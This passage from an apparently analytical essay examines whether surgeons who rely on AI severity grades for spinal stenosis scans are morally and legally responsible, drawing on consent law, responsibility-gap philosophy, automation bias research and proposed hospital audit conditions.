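Even a perfect grade could not determine whether relief from leg pain is worth the risks of an operation to the 68-year-old. James Weinstein, a surgeon who led the SPORT trial, and the physician Ogan Gurel argued in the Los Angeles Times in July 2026 that for many common conditions the evidence does not favour one treatment, so the best choice depends on what the patient wants. Two patients with the same scan may be right to choose differently, because some people with back pain want to return to physical work as soon as possible, while others will accept a slower recovery to avoid surgery.

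A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the surgeon thinks there is a 70% chance that an operation will leave a patient better off than waiting and a 30% chance that it will leave them worse off. Surgery is the better choice if:

chance of being better off × value of being better off > chance of being worse off × cost of being worse off

One patient misses long walks and would mind getting worse as much as they would value getting better. Surgery is the better choice for this patient, because 0.7 × 1 is greater than 0.3 × 1. Another patient cares for a disabled spouse and would mind getting worse three times as much as they would value getting better. Waiting is better for this patient, because 0.7 × 1 is less than 0.3 × 3, or 0.9.

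If a correct grade of "severe" raised the chance of benefit to 80%, surgery would become the better choice for the carer too, since 0.8 is greater than 0.6. The grade can therefore affect the decision, but the number 3 can come only from the patient, and few people could state it so exactly.

Weinstein and Gurel say that AI cannot address what matters most to a patient. This is too strong. A severity grade does not reflect a patient's goals, but software could ask about them. (Weinstein also works for Microsoft, which develops AI systems.) Their argument applies only when the options are about equally good medically, so it would not apply to a patient with cauda equina syndrome, for whom delay may cause permanent damage.

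Preferences also depend on what the patient believes. Weinstein and Gurel describe a retired teacher who arrived frightened after an AI symptom checker favoured an invasive heart procedure. The doctors learned from talking to the teacher that the main goals were to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, which medication suited better. The 68-year-old might similarly hear "severe" as a warning of paralysis and ask for surgery out of fear. The surgeon should correct that belief before treating the request as the patient's preference.

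The surgeon judges which treatments are medically reasonable and recommends one. The patient's part of the decision is to choose among them or refuse them all. The patient does not have to decide whether the software or the radiologist is right.

### Does consent shift responsibility?

Consent shifts some responsibility to the patient. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* wanted the law to treat patients as adults who take responsibility for the risks they choose to run. Suppose that in version A the surgeon took a careful history, explained the options and operated well, but the patient's pain got worse. The patient accepted that risk, so the worse pain alone does not give them a claim, although the surgeon still owes them an explanation.

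However, Hall points out that a careless doctor is liable even after disclosing the risks that carelessness could cause. Suppose the 68-year-old signed a form stating that software may misgrade scans, and the surgeon then booked the operation without taking a history or reading the radiologist's report. The patient accepted that a grade might be wrong despite reasonable care, but did not accept the surgeon's negligence in skipping those checks.

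The patient also cannot accept a risk that nobody mentioned. If the developer knew that its software graded scans from this hospital's machine too high and told no one, the patient's consent does not excuse the developer.

General consent forms do little to change this. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes forms that patients must accept to get care at the clinic, but rarely read or understand because they are so long. Some American health systems now add a passage about AI to their consent forms for imaging. But patients sign those forms before the scan, so they cannot learn from them whether two readings of it disagree.

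If the surgeon in version A said only "the AI says severe", the patient did not give informed consent, because the patient did not know that the radiologist disagreed, that the examination was normal or that waiting was a reasonable choice. The surgeon then bears most of the responsibility for the choice, because the patient relied on an incomplete account.

### What the surgeon might say

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* suggests that a clinician briefly explain what a tool estimated, what the clinician checked and where the tool may fit the patient poorly, then return to the patient's choice. Suppose that the 68-year-old's pain eases on bending forward, that months of physiotherapy have not helped, and that the developer expects about 30% of "severe" grades to be wrong in a clinic like this one. The surgeon might say:

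> "A computer program graded the narrowing on your scan as severe, but the radiologist called it moderate. The program's makers expect about 3 in 10 of its 'severe' grades to be wrong in a clinic like ours. The grade describes how narrow the canal looks. We can't tell from it how much pain you should have, and it doesn't mean you're about to lose the use of your legs. Your strength and reflexes are normal, so the reason to operate would be to relieve your pain. The pain eases when you lean forward, so I think the narrowing is probably causing it. I'd offer you the operation whichever reading is right. You could also carry on without surgery and see me again in three months. About a third of people improve that way, and most of the others stay about the same, though waiting a long time may make a later operation less successful. Of patients who have the operation, about 1 in 5 say a year later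 that they are no better or are worse, including about 1 in 17 who say they are much worse. Surgery can also tear the membrane around the nerves, and some people need another operation. What would you most like to be able to do that you can't do now? What worries you most about having the operation, or about waiting?"

The surgeon could then ask the patient to explain the options in their own words, to check whether the explanation had been clear. If the patient chose to wait, the surgeon would also tell them to come in at once if they developed new weakness, numbness between the legs or trouble passing urine.

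Some of these sentences would have to change with the facts. If the advice depended on which reading was correct, the surgeon should say so and ask the radiologist to look again before the patient decides. If nobody had measured the software's error rate on similar patients, the surgeon should say, "We don't know how often the program is wrong for people like you."

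## Is a surgeon morally responsible for relying on a grade they cannot check?

A surgeon who explains both readings to the patient has been honest about the doubt but has not resolved it, and still cannot see how the software arrived at "severe". If the grade is wrong and the operation leaves the patient worse off, a court may decide who pays, but whether the surgeon deserves blame is a separate question.

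### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that someone can be blamed only if they had control over what they did and knew what they were doing.

The surgeon in version A clearly had control over the decision to operate. Surgery for lumbar stenosis is rarely urgent, nobody forced the surgeon to recommend it, and there was time to ask the radiologist to look again. Some users of automated systems have far less control, including drivers who get it back too late to make a useful choice. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

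The surgeon had no control over the grade and cannot fairly be blamed for the software's misreading of the scan, but recommending the operation was the surgeon's own act. Automation bias somewhat weakens the surgeon's control over that recommendation, since a wrong output can sway even trained doctors, but the surgeon could still have decided not to recommend the operation.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because the surgeon might be ignorant of several things. Any competent surgeon knows that the operation could leave the patient worse off and that software sometimes misgrades scans. But the surgeon in version A did not know that this particular grade was wrong. That ignorance excuses the surgeon only if they could not reasonably have found out. The radiologist's "moderate" was a warning, and a phone call might have settled the matter. If the radiologist had also written "severe",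 the excuse would be much stronger.

Even when both conditions hold, Porter and colleagues reserve blame for someone who fell short of the care owed to others.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that software which learns from examples can cause harm for which no person is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument in 2004. It runs roughly as follows:

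1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker controls the design, and the manual passes control to the user by stating what the machine will do.
3. With a machine that learns, the maker loses much of this control. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so the maker can only test it from outside. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings that the maker cannot predict.
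4. The user does not gain the control that the maker lost. A person often cannot supervise a machine that has more information or works faster, and sometimes supervision costs too much.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that nobody will have had enough control over some harms. Blaming the maker or the user for these harms would be unjust, so nobody is responsible for them, though someone normally would be.

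Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. The user is responsible if the candle burns down a house in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. The maker of a learning machine cannot write a manual that separates normal from faulty behaviour as clearly, because the machine will make some mistakes even when it works as designed.

Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its programmers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. He thinks they are not to blame when it diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, provided that everyone knew of this limitation beforehand.

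The third premise only partly fits a severity grade. A surgeon cannot read a neural network's reasoning, but the software does not keep learning in the hospital if the developer locks it before release. The fourth premise fits less well. Matthias dismisses the idea of having a human expert check each diagnosis because the cancer software was meant for places without an expert. The invented case has a radiologist and a surgeon, so his argument covers it only if neither can catch the error. That is plausible when the grade is wrong by one category and nobody has questioned it, but much less plausible when a radiologist has already contradicted it.

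### Uncertainty in ordinary medicine

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) argues that "mere uncertainty is no barrier to the allocation of responsibility". A doctor never knows for certain that a cancer will respond to a drug. If the patient dies, people judge the doctor by whether prescribing it was justified given what the doctor knew about the odds. They can judge a decision to rely on AI in the same way.

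On this view, the designer is responsible for how the software performs, the doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating doctor is responsible for acting on its output. If they all did their jobs properly and the patient still came to harm, the case resembles an unforeseeable allergic reaction, in that nobody did wrong. Sparrow and Hatherley think a real gap in responsibility would open only if the software were an agent that could itself share the moral responsibility, and they did not expect such a system in the foreseeable future.

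They therefore reject the first premise as Matthias uses it. He thinks control requires predicting what the machine will do in the particular case, while they think a person only needs to be able to judge the risk of relying on it. Matthias would reject their comparison with a drug. He grants that someone might know that 97% of lifts perform close to their best, but says that knowing this does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible when an error occurs.

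Sparrow and Hatherley have the better argument. Surgeons know the results of decompression only as statistics. If statistical knowledge were not enough to make a surgeon responsible, no surgeon would be responsible for any operation, with or without software.

Part of the dispute is about words. Matthias describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, he argues, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Sparrow and Hatherley could agree, but they would call it bad luck, whereas Matthias worries that such cases are becoming common enough to undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

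Their reply holds only if the machine is "sufficiently reliable" at its task. A doctor who prescribes a licensed drug can look up how often it fails, but a surgeon often can't find out how often the grade is wrong on the hospital's own scanners and patients. Relying on the grade is then like prescribing a drug that nobody has tested on patients like this one, and a doctor who did that casually would be at fault. Sparrow and Hatherley's argument therefore excuses the surgeon in version A only if relying on the grade was reasonable.

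### Taking the software's word for it

Surgeons constantly rely on things they have not checked themselves. Philosophers call it testimony when someone believes a claim because another person has told them. A grade looks like testimony, but it differs from the other reports that reach a surgeon:

| Source | Based on | Can the surgeon ask for reasons? | Usual grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | A sample from the patient | Rarely, but the laboratory can repeat the test | Regular checks against samples with known values |
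| Radiologist's report | The scan and the referral | Yes | Training, examinations, past reports |
| Colleague's second opinion | The scan, the history and often a fresh examination | Yes | Training, reputation, shared cases |
| AI grade | The scan | Usually not | Published tests, often on other hospitals' scans |

Relying on a result is not careless merely because the surgeon cannot explain it. Few surgeons could explain the chemistry of a potassium test, but nobody blames them for using one. They trust the test because the laboratory regularly checks its machines and a technician can rerun a suspicious sample. Rerunning the same software on the same scan, however, will usually just reproduce the grade.

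People are opaque too. Matthias remarks that nobody can look inside another person's head, so societies use examinations and tests to find out what people know. The surgeon trusts the radiologist's reading partly because the radiologist has passed such tests.

But a radiologist can answer questions. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper, draws this contrast with medical AI and likens relying on the AI to placing a "calculated bet". If the surgeon calls, the radiologist might say, "I can still see fluid around the nerve roots, so I called it moderate." The surgeon can then look for the fluid on the image, and either of them may notice a mistake.

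A radiologist also vouches for the report. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than an instrument reading does. Software cannot take responsibility for anything. The developer can, but it normally vouches for average performance and, with the cleared spinal products, asks the user to confirm each measurement. Unless someone did so, nobody has vouched for the "severe" grade on the 68-year-old's report. A surgeon can pass some of the blame to a radiologist who misled them, but not to software in the same way, though the developer may deserve blame for other reasons.

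### What makes reliance reasonable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that good evidence of software's reliability can justify believing its results, even if nobody can fully explain how it produces them. That evidence can come from testing the software, checking that it still works when conditions change, its record in use and the expert knowledge that went into it. Sparrow and Hatherley take a similar view of accuracy, borrowing the philosopher Alex London's example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked.

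Aspirin had a long record in patients like those who were taking it, and a surgeon needs the same kind of record for a grade before relying on it. Even a good record supports relying on a grade only when there is no particular reason to doubt it, and the radiologist's assessment of "moderate" is such a reason.

Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify a doctor acting on it. This is especially true of a severity grade, which does not show what is causing the pain. If the patient's history supports an operation whichever reading is right, the surgeon barely relies on the grade, so being unable to check it hardly matters. But when the grade determines whether to operate, the surgeon is basing the decision on the evidence they are least able to check.

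Opacity is also a problem even when the grade is accurate. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that respecting people means being able to justify how one treats them with reasons they could recognise as relevant. They doubt that a black box's output counts as such a reason, since nobody can follow or evaluate how the software reached it. A patient who asks why the surgeon operated can assess the answer "because your pain eased when you leaned forward", but can do little with "because the software graded it severe".

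### When the software and a doctor disagree

*On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) compares a doctor disagreeing with an algorithm to two equally skilled experts disagreeing with each other. Experts who disagree should usually become less confident, but they can compare reasons and find out who made a mistake. A doctor cannot do this with an opaque algorithm and may not know whether it should count as an equal. Grote and Berens worry that this uncertainty undermines the doctor's authority. The doctor may then defer to the software because it feels safer, which is understandable but not a good reason to operate.

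Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The AI provides a second opinion. If it matches the opinion of the doctor in charge, the doctor can go ahead, and if it differs, another human expert gives an opinion. The final judgement then rests with people who can explain themselves.

In the invented case, a second radiologist would read the scan under the rule. Suppose that the software and both radiologists each have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make mistakes independently, and that 20% of such canals are severe. When the software and the first radiologist disagree, the chance that the canal is severe is 20%. A second radiologist's reading of "severe" would raise it to about 69%, and a reading of "moderate" would lower it to about 3%. The real changes would probably be smaller, because the canals on which readers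 disagree tend to be borderline.

Under the same assumptions, the software and the first radiologist would disagree on 18 levels in every 100, which is a lot of extra reading for a busy department. They would also agree on a wrong answer for about 1 level in 100, and the rule would not catch it. These shared errors would be more common if the software had learned the radiologists' habits.

A surgeon who cannot check a grade personally may still be able to get someone else to check it. The surgeon in version A could have asked for a second radiologist even without a formal rule. When a grade is contested and the operation is elective, not asking is a fault, unless the operation was justified on either reading.

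### Blaming the nearest person

In other cases, responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system, as Elish (2019) found in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of well-known accidents and their press coverage. An outline of a talk by Elish, published by the ethnography organisation EPIC, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

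One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They made serious mistakes, but others had designed the automation and the training that left them unprepared.

The person in the crumple zone may still be partly at fault. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent, but argue that it was unfair for her alone to face criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

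Lawton and colleagues similarly fear that doctors will absorb legal liability for an AI's mistakes, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. NHS guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, but the professional may know nothing about the data used to train the software. If the AI disagrees with the doctor, even a doctor who formed a view first must either treat it like a knowledgeable colleague or largely ignore it.

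They also point to the harm that mistakes do to doctors, some of whom develop depression or post-traumatic stress after injuring a patient. Learning from the mistake often helps them recover. If nobody can explain the software's error, a doctor may learn only to stop trusting the software. (The lead author, Tom Lawton, runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and listed himself among the paper's competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

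Lawton and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to software that recommends a treatment. They say that most radiology AI only gives doctors information, and think a doctor should feel more comfortable accepting liability for a decision made with real understanding and agency. A severity grade is information, so by their reasoning the surgeon in version A is in a less unfair position than a doctor whose software recommends operating. That changes if the hospital or the surgeon's colleagues treat "severe" as an instruction.

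Even organisations that defend doctors do not claim that the software's mistake clears the doctor. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) calls it inequitable for doctors to bear all the liability for a defective tool. In one of its invented cases, a GP follows an AI recommendation to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds badly. In another, a radiologist is reassured by the AI's all-clear and misses a lung cancer. In both cases, Medical Protection wants the developer to share the liability with the doctor.

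### Trusted, and paid, to bear the burden

A critic might reply that surgeons accept this burden when they take the job. They choose their tools, patients trust them, and hospitals pay them well to make hard decisions with imperfect information. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, defend a formal version of this idea for military robots, in which a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robot does, even without having caused it. A surgeon's job could include a similar promise about software.

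The claim about choice fails if the hospital adds the grade to every scan report. The argument from trust is better. The 68-year-old patient cannot assess the software and depends on the surgeon to filter out bad information. That dependence gives the surgeon a demanding duty to be careful and to explain the decision afterwards. But a duty has to be achievable, as Porter and colleagues insist, and a patient's trust does not help a surgeon detect an error that no competent surgeon could detect.

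Paying someone can justify making them bear a cost, which is partly why surgeons carry insurance, but it cannot make a careful person blameworthy. A hotel can pay a manager to apologise for a power cut the manager did not cause. Similarly, a surgeon who accepts responsibility in advance owes the patient answers, and perhaps money, but deserves blame only for doing something wrong.

### Explanation and repair without blame

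In *Moral Luck* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that no bystander feels, and people would think badly of him if he shrugged it off, though they would try to comfort him by saying it was not his fault. He has a special connection to the death even though he does not deserve blame.

Suppose the surgeon in version A had the scan reread, took a full history and still operated on a patient who got worse. This surgeon owes the patient continued care and an honest account of the decision, including the part the grade played. If the grade might have been wrong, the surgeon should also report it to the hospital and the developer, since the same error may affect other patients. The patient may also need money, and compensation does not have to depend on blame. New Zealand, for example, compensates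 patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue against leaving responsibility gaps alone, although the philosopher Lauritz Munch suggests the gaps might be welcome because they spare individuals from unfair blame. They say that when nobody has worked out in advance who must do what, the person nearest to the accident is more likely to be blamed unfairly, and others learn less from it. They favour a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear.

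"Nobody is to blame" could become a convenient excuse after any bad result. It is a fair verdict only after someone has looked for fault, including fault from long before the operation.

### Earlier fault

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyes. The doctor does what seems best and does not know the danger, but would have known it if they had read a recent medical journal. If the doctor deserves blame, it is because they failed to read the journal earlier.

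With a severity grade, the earlier failure might be adopting software that nobody had tested on local scans, or continuing to use it after radiologists had repeatedly disagreed with it. The people who made those decisions had control over them, even if nobody could have detected the wrong grade on the day. Earlier fault therefore closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate point, though it may be the main one for a patient who wants to hold someone to account.

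The surgeon may not be the person most at fault, however. If a hospital committee bought the software without testing it, most of the blame for that belongs to the committee and the managers who allowed it. The surgeon's own earlier fault could be a smaller one, such as using the grades for a year without asking how often they were wrong.

The earlier fault must also have contributed to the harm. If a test on 50 local scans would have found nothing unusual, skipping it was careless but did not lead to this operation. The person must also have been able to foresee the kind of harm that followed. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that people often could not have foreseen where an earlier choice would lead. This is a serious problem for the theory in general but a small one here, because anyone who buys grading software can foresee that wrong grades might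 lead to wrong operations.

### Where the verdicts differ

These views agree about a surgeon who operates on the grade alone without examining the patient, but they disagree about less clear cases. Suppose that in version A the canal was only moderately narrow, and the surgeon took a proper history but let the grade decide an otherwise even choice without asking for another reading. In version B, the canal was severely narrow, an early operation would have saved the strength in the foot, and the surgeon accepted the radiologist's reading over the software's. In both versions, the hospital had never tested the software.

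| View | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Control and knowledge | The surgeon is partly to blame for not asking for another reading | The surgeon is less to blame, because normal strength made the weakness hard to foresee |
| Matthias's gap | Nobody is responsible if no one could have caught the error | There is no gap, because the software was right |
| Sparrow and Hatherley | The surgeon is to blame if relying on an untested grade was unreasonable | The surgeon is to blame only if rejecting the grade was unreasonable |
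| Grade as testimony | The surgeon gave too much weight to a reading that nobody had vouched for | The surgeon reasonably preferred a reader who could give reasons |
| Moral crumple zone | Much of the blame belongs to the developer and the hospital | The argument is weak, because the software did not fail |
| Responsibility without blame | The surgeon owes an explanation and help | The surgeon owes the same, and should admit to having rejected the grade |
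| Earlier fault | The hospital is to blame if a test would have exposed the problem | The hospital is to blame if a test would have shown that the grade deserved trust |

The idea of a moral crumple zone can excuse only the surgeon who followed the software. The surgeon in version B cannot blame a faulty system and may look stubborn in hindsight, even though the advice to wait was reasonable. Blaming the surgeons for an earlier fault treats them more alike, because without a local test, neither had good grounds for deciding how much weight to give the word "severe".

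The verdict is also most likely to change in Version B. Sparrow and Hatherley expect that once machines achieve better patient outcomes than doctors at the same task, doctors will be morally obliged to defer to them. Nobody has shown such an improvement for severity grades. If trials showed that patients did better when surgeons followed the grade, general distrust of software would no longer be enough to justify rejecting one, and the surgeon would need a reason specific to the patient.

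## Does keeping the surgeon as final decision-maker preserve accountability?

Companies, hospitals and regulators often answer worries about medical AI by saying that a doctor makes the final decision. The developer in the Alabama heart-screening case wrote this into its licence, and NHS guidance requires it. If this arrangement keeps someone accountable, a wrong grade is manageable, because the surgeon will either reject it or be held responsible for it.

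Keeping the surgeon as final decision-maker requires them both to decide whether a patient should have an operation and to catch the software's mistakes. A surgeon may be good at choosing patients and still have no way to notice that the software's grade is one category too high. An argument for holding the surgeon accountable for the decision may therefore not justify holding them accountable for the grade.

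### The case for one named person

The patient in version A knows to ask the surgeon, who examined them, recommended the operation and performed it. No other contributor can explain how the leg pain, the normal reflexes, the two readings and the patient's own wishes led to the recommendation.

Jacobs (2026), a professor of surgery, argues in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that accountability comes from continuity. Traditionally, the same surgeon took the history, examined the patient, explained the plan, operated and discussed the result afterwards. Jacobs fears that shift work and remote or autonomous robots are disrupting this continuity. The decision to operate for spinal stenosis still mostly preserves it, since the surgeon who reads the grade also meets the patient.

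A licensed person can also face consequences that a company cannot. A medical board can restrict or revoke a surgeon's licence, and it can usually act on careless conduct even if the patient was not harmed and has no negligence claim.

Surgeons have a reason to take care when they alone must answer for a decision. If six contributors shared the responsibility equally, each might leave the checking to the others. A surgeon is more likely to spend a few minutes calling the radiologist if nobody else would have to explain why the call wasn't made.

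### What surgeons and their organisations say

Surgeons seem to accept this role. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes six focus groups that Duffourc and colleagues held with 18 surgeons, 11 from the European Union and 7 from the United States. The surgeons doubted that AI was yet part of the standard of care, but agreed that they remain responsible when they use it. They were also sceptical that manufacturers would ever be liable, so some may have accepted responsibility because they expected nobody else to be held responsible. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and preferred gastrointestinal surgeons because the discussion used a colorectal operation as its example. The views of 18 volunteers recruited this way cannot be generalised to spine surgeons.

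*Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, a survey in Ireland, found that most surgeons and most medical students thought several parties should share the primary responsibility for complications arising from AI. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a surgeon can accept some responsibility without wanting all of it. The survey also found that 64.3% of consultants (senior specialists) had little or no concern about liability, while 71.1% of surgical trainees had moderate to extreme concern.

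Professional bodies mostly hold the doctor primarily responsible. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. It also advised that doctors be ready to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. But medical boards have no power over software companies, so the federation's position does not rule out holding developers accountable too.

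The surgical societies are less definite. Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for one of them, report that surgeons see themselves as the "captain of the ship" and that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. They also want developers and hospitals to share liability, as the American Medical Association does in its framework. The American College of Surgeons published Jacobs's essay with a disclaimer that the opinions are his own. He asks whether the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer or programmer should be accountable, and wants an answer before a patient is harmed.

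Vaishya and Vaish say that a surgeon remains responsible even when the AI system recommends an inappropriate operation. Tomlin (2023) writes in a hospital magazine article, *The Doctor Is Still the Boss in the AI Era*, that clinicians should always remain liable for their tools, although the ethicist quoted there puts the burden on the people who create AI as well as those who use it.

### When the surgeon only signs

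Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A surgeon might, for example, see the word "severe" at the top of a report but have no time to open the images, no error rates, and a manager who asks about every grade that surgeons reject. The booking form this surgeon signs would look the same as one signed by a colleague who spent half an hour on the decision.

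Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 such policies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let a government agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this job. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice.
3. The overseer therefore does not fix the algorithm's flaws. But because there is an overseer, the algorithm seems safe enough to adopt, so the policy legitimises a flawed system.
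4. When the system harms someone, blame falls on the overseer instead of the leaders who chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

The third step is the most original, because it implies that a human check can weaken earlier checks. Suppose a member of the hospital's purchasing committee asks what will happen if the grades are wrong. Someone replies that the surgeon makes the final decision, so the committee doesn't test the software on 50 local scans. The surgeon assumes that the committee did test it, and so doesn't check the grades either.

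Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. A hospital could apply the same rule by asking for evidence that surgeons catch wrong grades, but nobody seems to have that evidence.

Green wrote about government decisions, so the argument needs some adjustment for surgery. An official who reviews a risk score may have little information beyond the file the score was based on. A surgeon also has the patient's history and examination findings, so Green's second step is weak as a claim about the decision to operate. It is much stronger as a claim about the grade, because a surgeon can rarely tell from an examination that the grade is wrong.

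### An experiment on feeling responsible

People may also feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who watched videos of a delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, the drone met a problem such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

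Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Decisions improved only in the group with one action, so narrowing the choice to two or four had no measurable safety benefit. All groups held the developer about equally responsible. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's share of responsibility, which is unchanged according to the summary but differs between the groups with one and six actions in the results.

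Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. But participants who could choose between two or more actions felt more responsible than those with only one, even though nobody could have prevented the final crash. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. Still, having several actions to choose from may make a person feel responsible whether or not any of them would have helped.

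An AI grade removes none of the surgeon's options, so a surgeon is more like the simulation participants who had several actions available and would probably feel responsible for a bad result. This makes the focus groups less informative than they first appear, because surgeons' willingness to accept responsibility is evidence of how they see their role, and they could feel the same way about errors they had no chance of catching. However, the simulation participants were lay people, while a surgeon has professional duties and usually far more than seven seconds.

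### What control would have to mean

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define when a person is really in control of an automated system, and they set two conditions for this. They developed the idea for weapons but meant it to apply to other technology, such as self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person in that position might merely press a button when a light comes on.

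The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including its users, to respond to the facts and to the human reasons that matter. The test is how the system would have behaved if those facts or reasons had been different. In one example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Grading software that had learned the quirks of one scanner would fail in the same way on images from another.

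The test also applies to the surgeon's recommendation: would it have changed if bending forward had not eased the pain, or if the patient had cared more about avoiding an operation? If the surgeon would have booked the operation anyway after reading "severe" in the report, the decision was based on that word rather than on the patient's symptoms and preferences.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them accountable for its effects. Responsibility may trace back to an earlier failure, such as a hospital's purchase of untested software. If a pilot skips a pre-flight check of the collision-avoidance system and later cannot prevent a collision, responsibility traces back to the pilot, or to the designers if they made the check impossible.

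Tracing is too weak a test of whether the surgeon is accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still say that the system was under human control if the only person who understood the software were an engineer at the developer who had never met a patient, and the surgeon understood nothing about it. The surgeon can fairly answer for relying on the grade only if they understand its limits or can ask someone who does.

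### Seven conditions that a hospital can check

Ideas such as "meaningful" control are hard to audit, but a hospital could check the following:

| Condition | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|
| Access to the images | The scan opens beside the grade, with the measured level and outline marked |
| Known error rates | A local test gives the share of wrong "severe" grades, by scanner and age group |
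| Time | The clinic schedule leaves room to examine the patient and call the radiologist |
| Competence | The surgeon has passed a test that mixes wrong grades with right ones |
| Authority to reject without penalty | Surgeons do reject grades, and managers do not count it against them |
| A recorded reason | The file holds the grade, the software version and the surgeon's reason |
| Feedback on outcomes | The surgeon regularly sees results for their own patients, including those who waited |

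The competence condition probably fails in many hospitals. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* surveyed 122 members of the professional association for British and Irish colorectal surgery. Of these, 43.5% used AI daily, but only a third said they could explain key AI concepts. Knowing when a grade tends to be wrong matters more than being able to explain these concepts, and Hashimoto and colleagues argue that surgeons will learn this more from certified training on a tool's known failures than from repeated use. They also suggest that hospitals could have staff monitor AI use, much as pharmacists monitor prescriptions.

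An investigator would need more than the surgeon's note. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) begins with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an American court punished lawyers for citing unverifiable cases generated by a language model. It argues that after a surgical injury, someone will likewise ask on what basis a system produced its output, from which source and when. For a severity grade, the hospital should keep the images that the software used, its scores and the cutoff that applied that day. An investigator could then discover, for example, that a grade presented confidently as "severe" had scored only 51%.

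A policy can easily give surgeons the authority to reject the AI's grades, but the hospital's records show whether they use it. Suppose that 30% of "severe" grades are wrong and a surgeon catches half of those. The surgeon would then reject about 15% of "severe" grades, and the chance of accepting 40 in a row would be 0.85⁴⁰, or less than 1 in 600. A surgeon who has accepted 40 in a row is therefore almost certainly catching far fewer than half of the errors. The surgeon may be rushed, afraid to object or unable to see the errors, and the count doesn't show which. Whatever the reason, the hospital should stop treating that surgeon as a safeguard against wrong grades.

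Surgeons do not control most of these conditions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases. A surgeon can open the images and write down a reason, but learning the error rates requires systemic oversight, and managers decide how long an appointment lasts.

### The invented case, with and without the conditions

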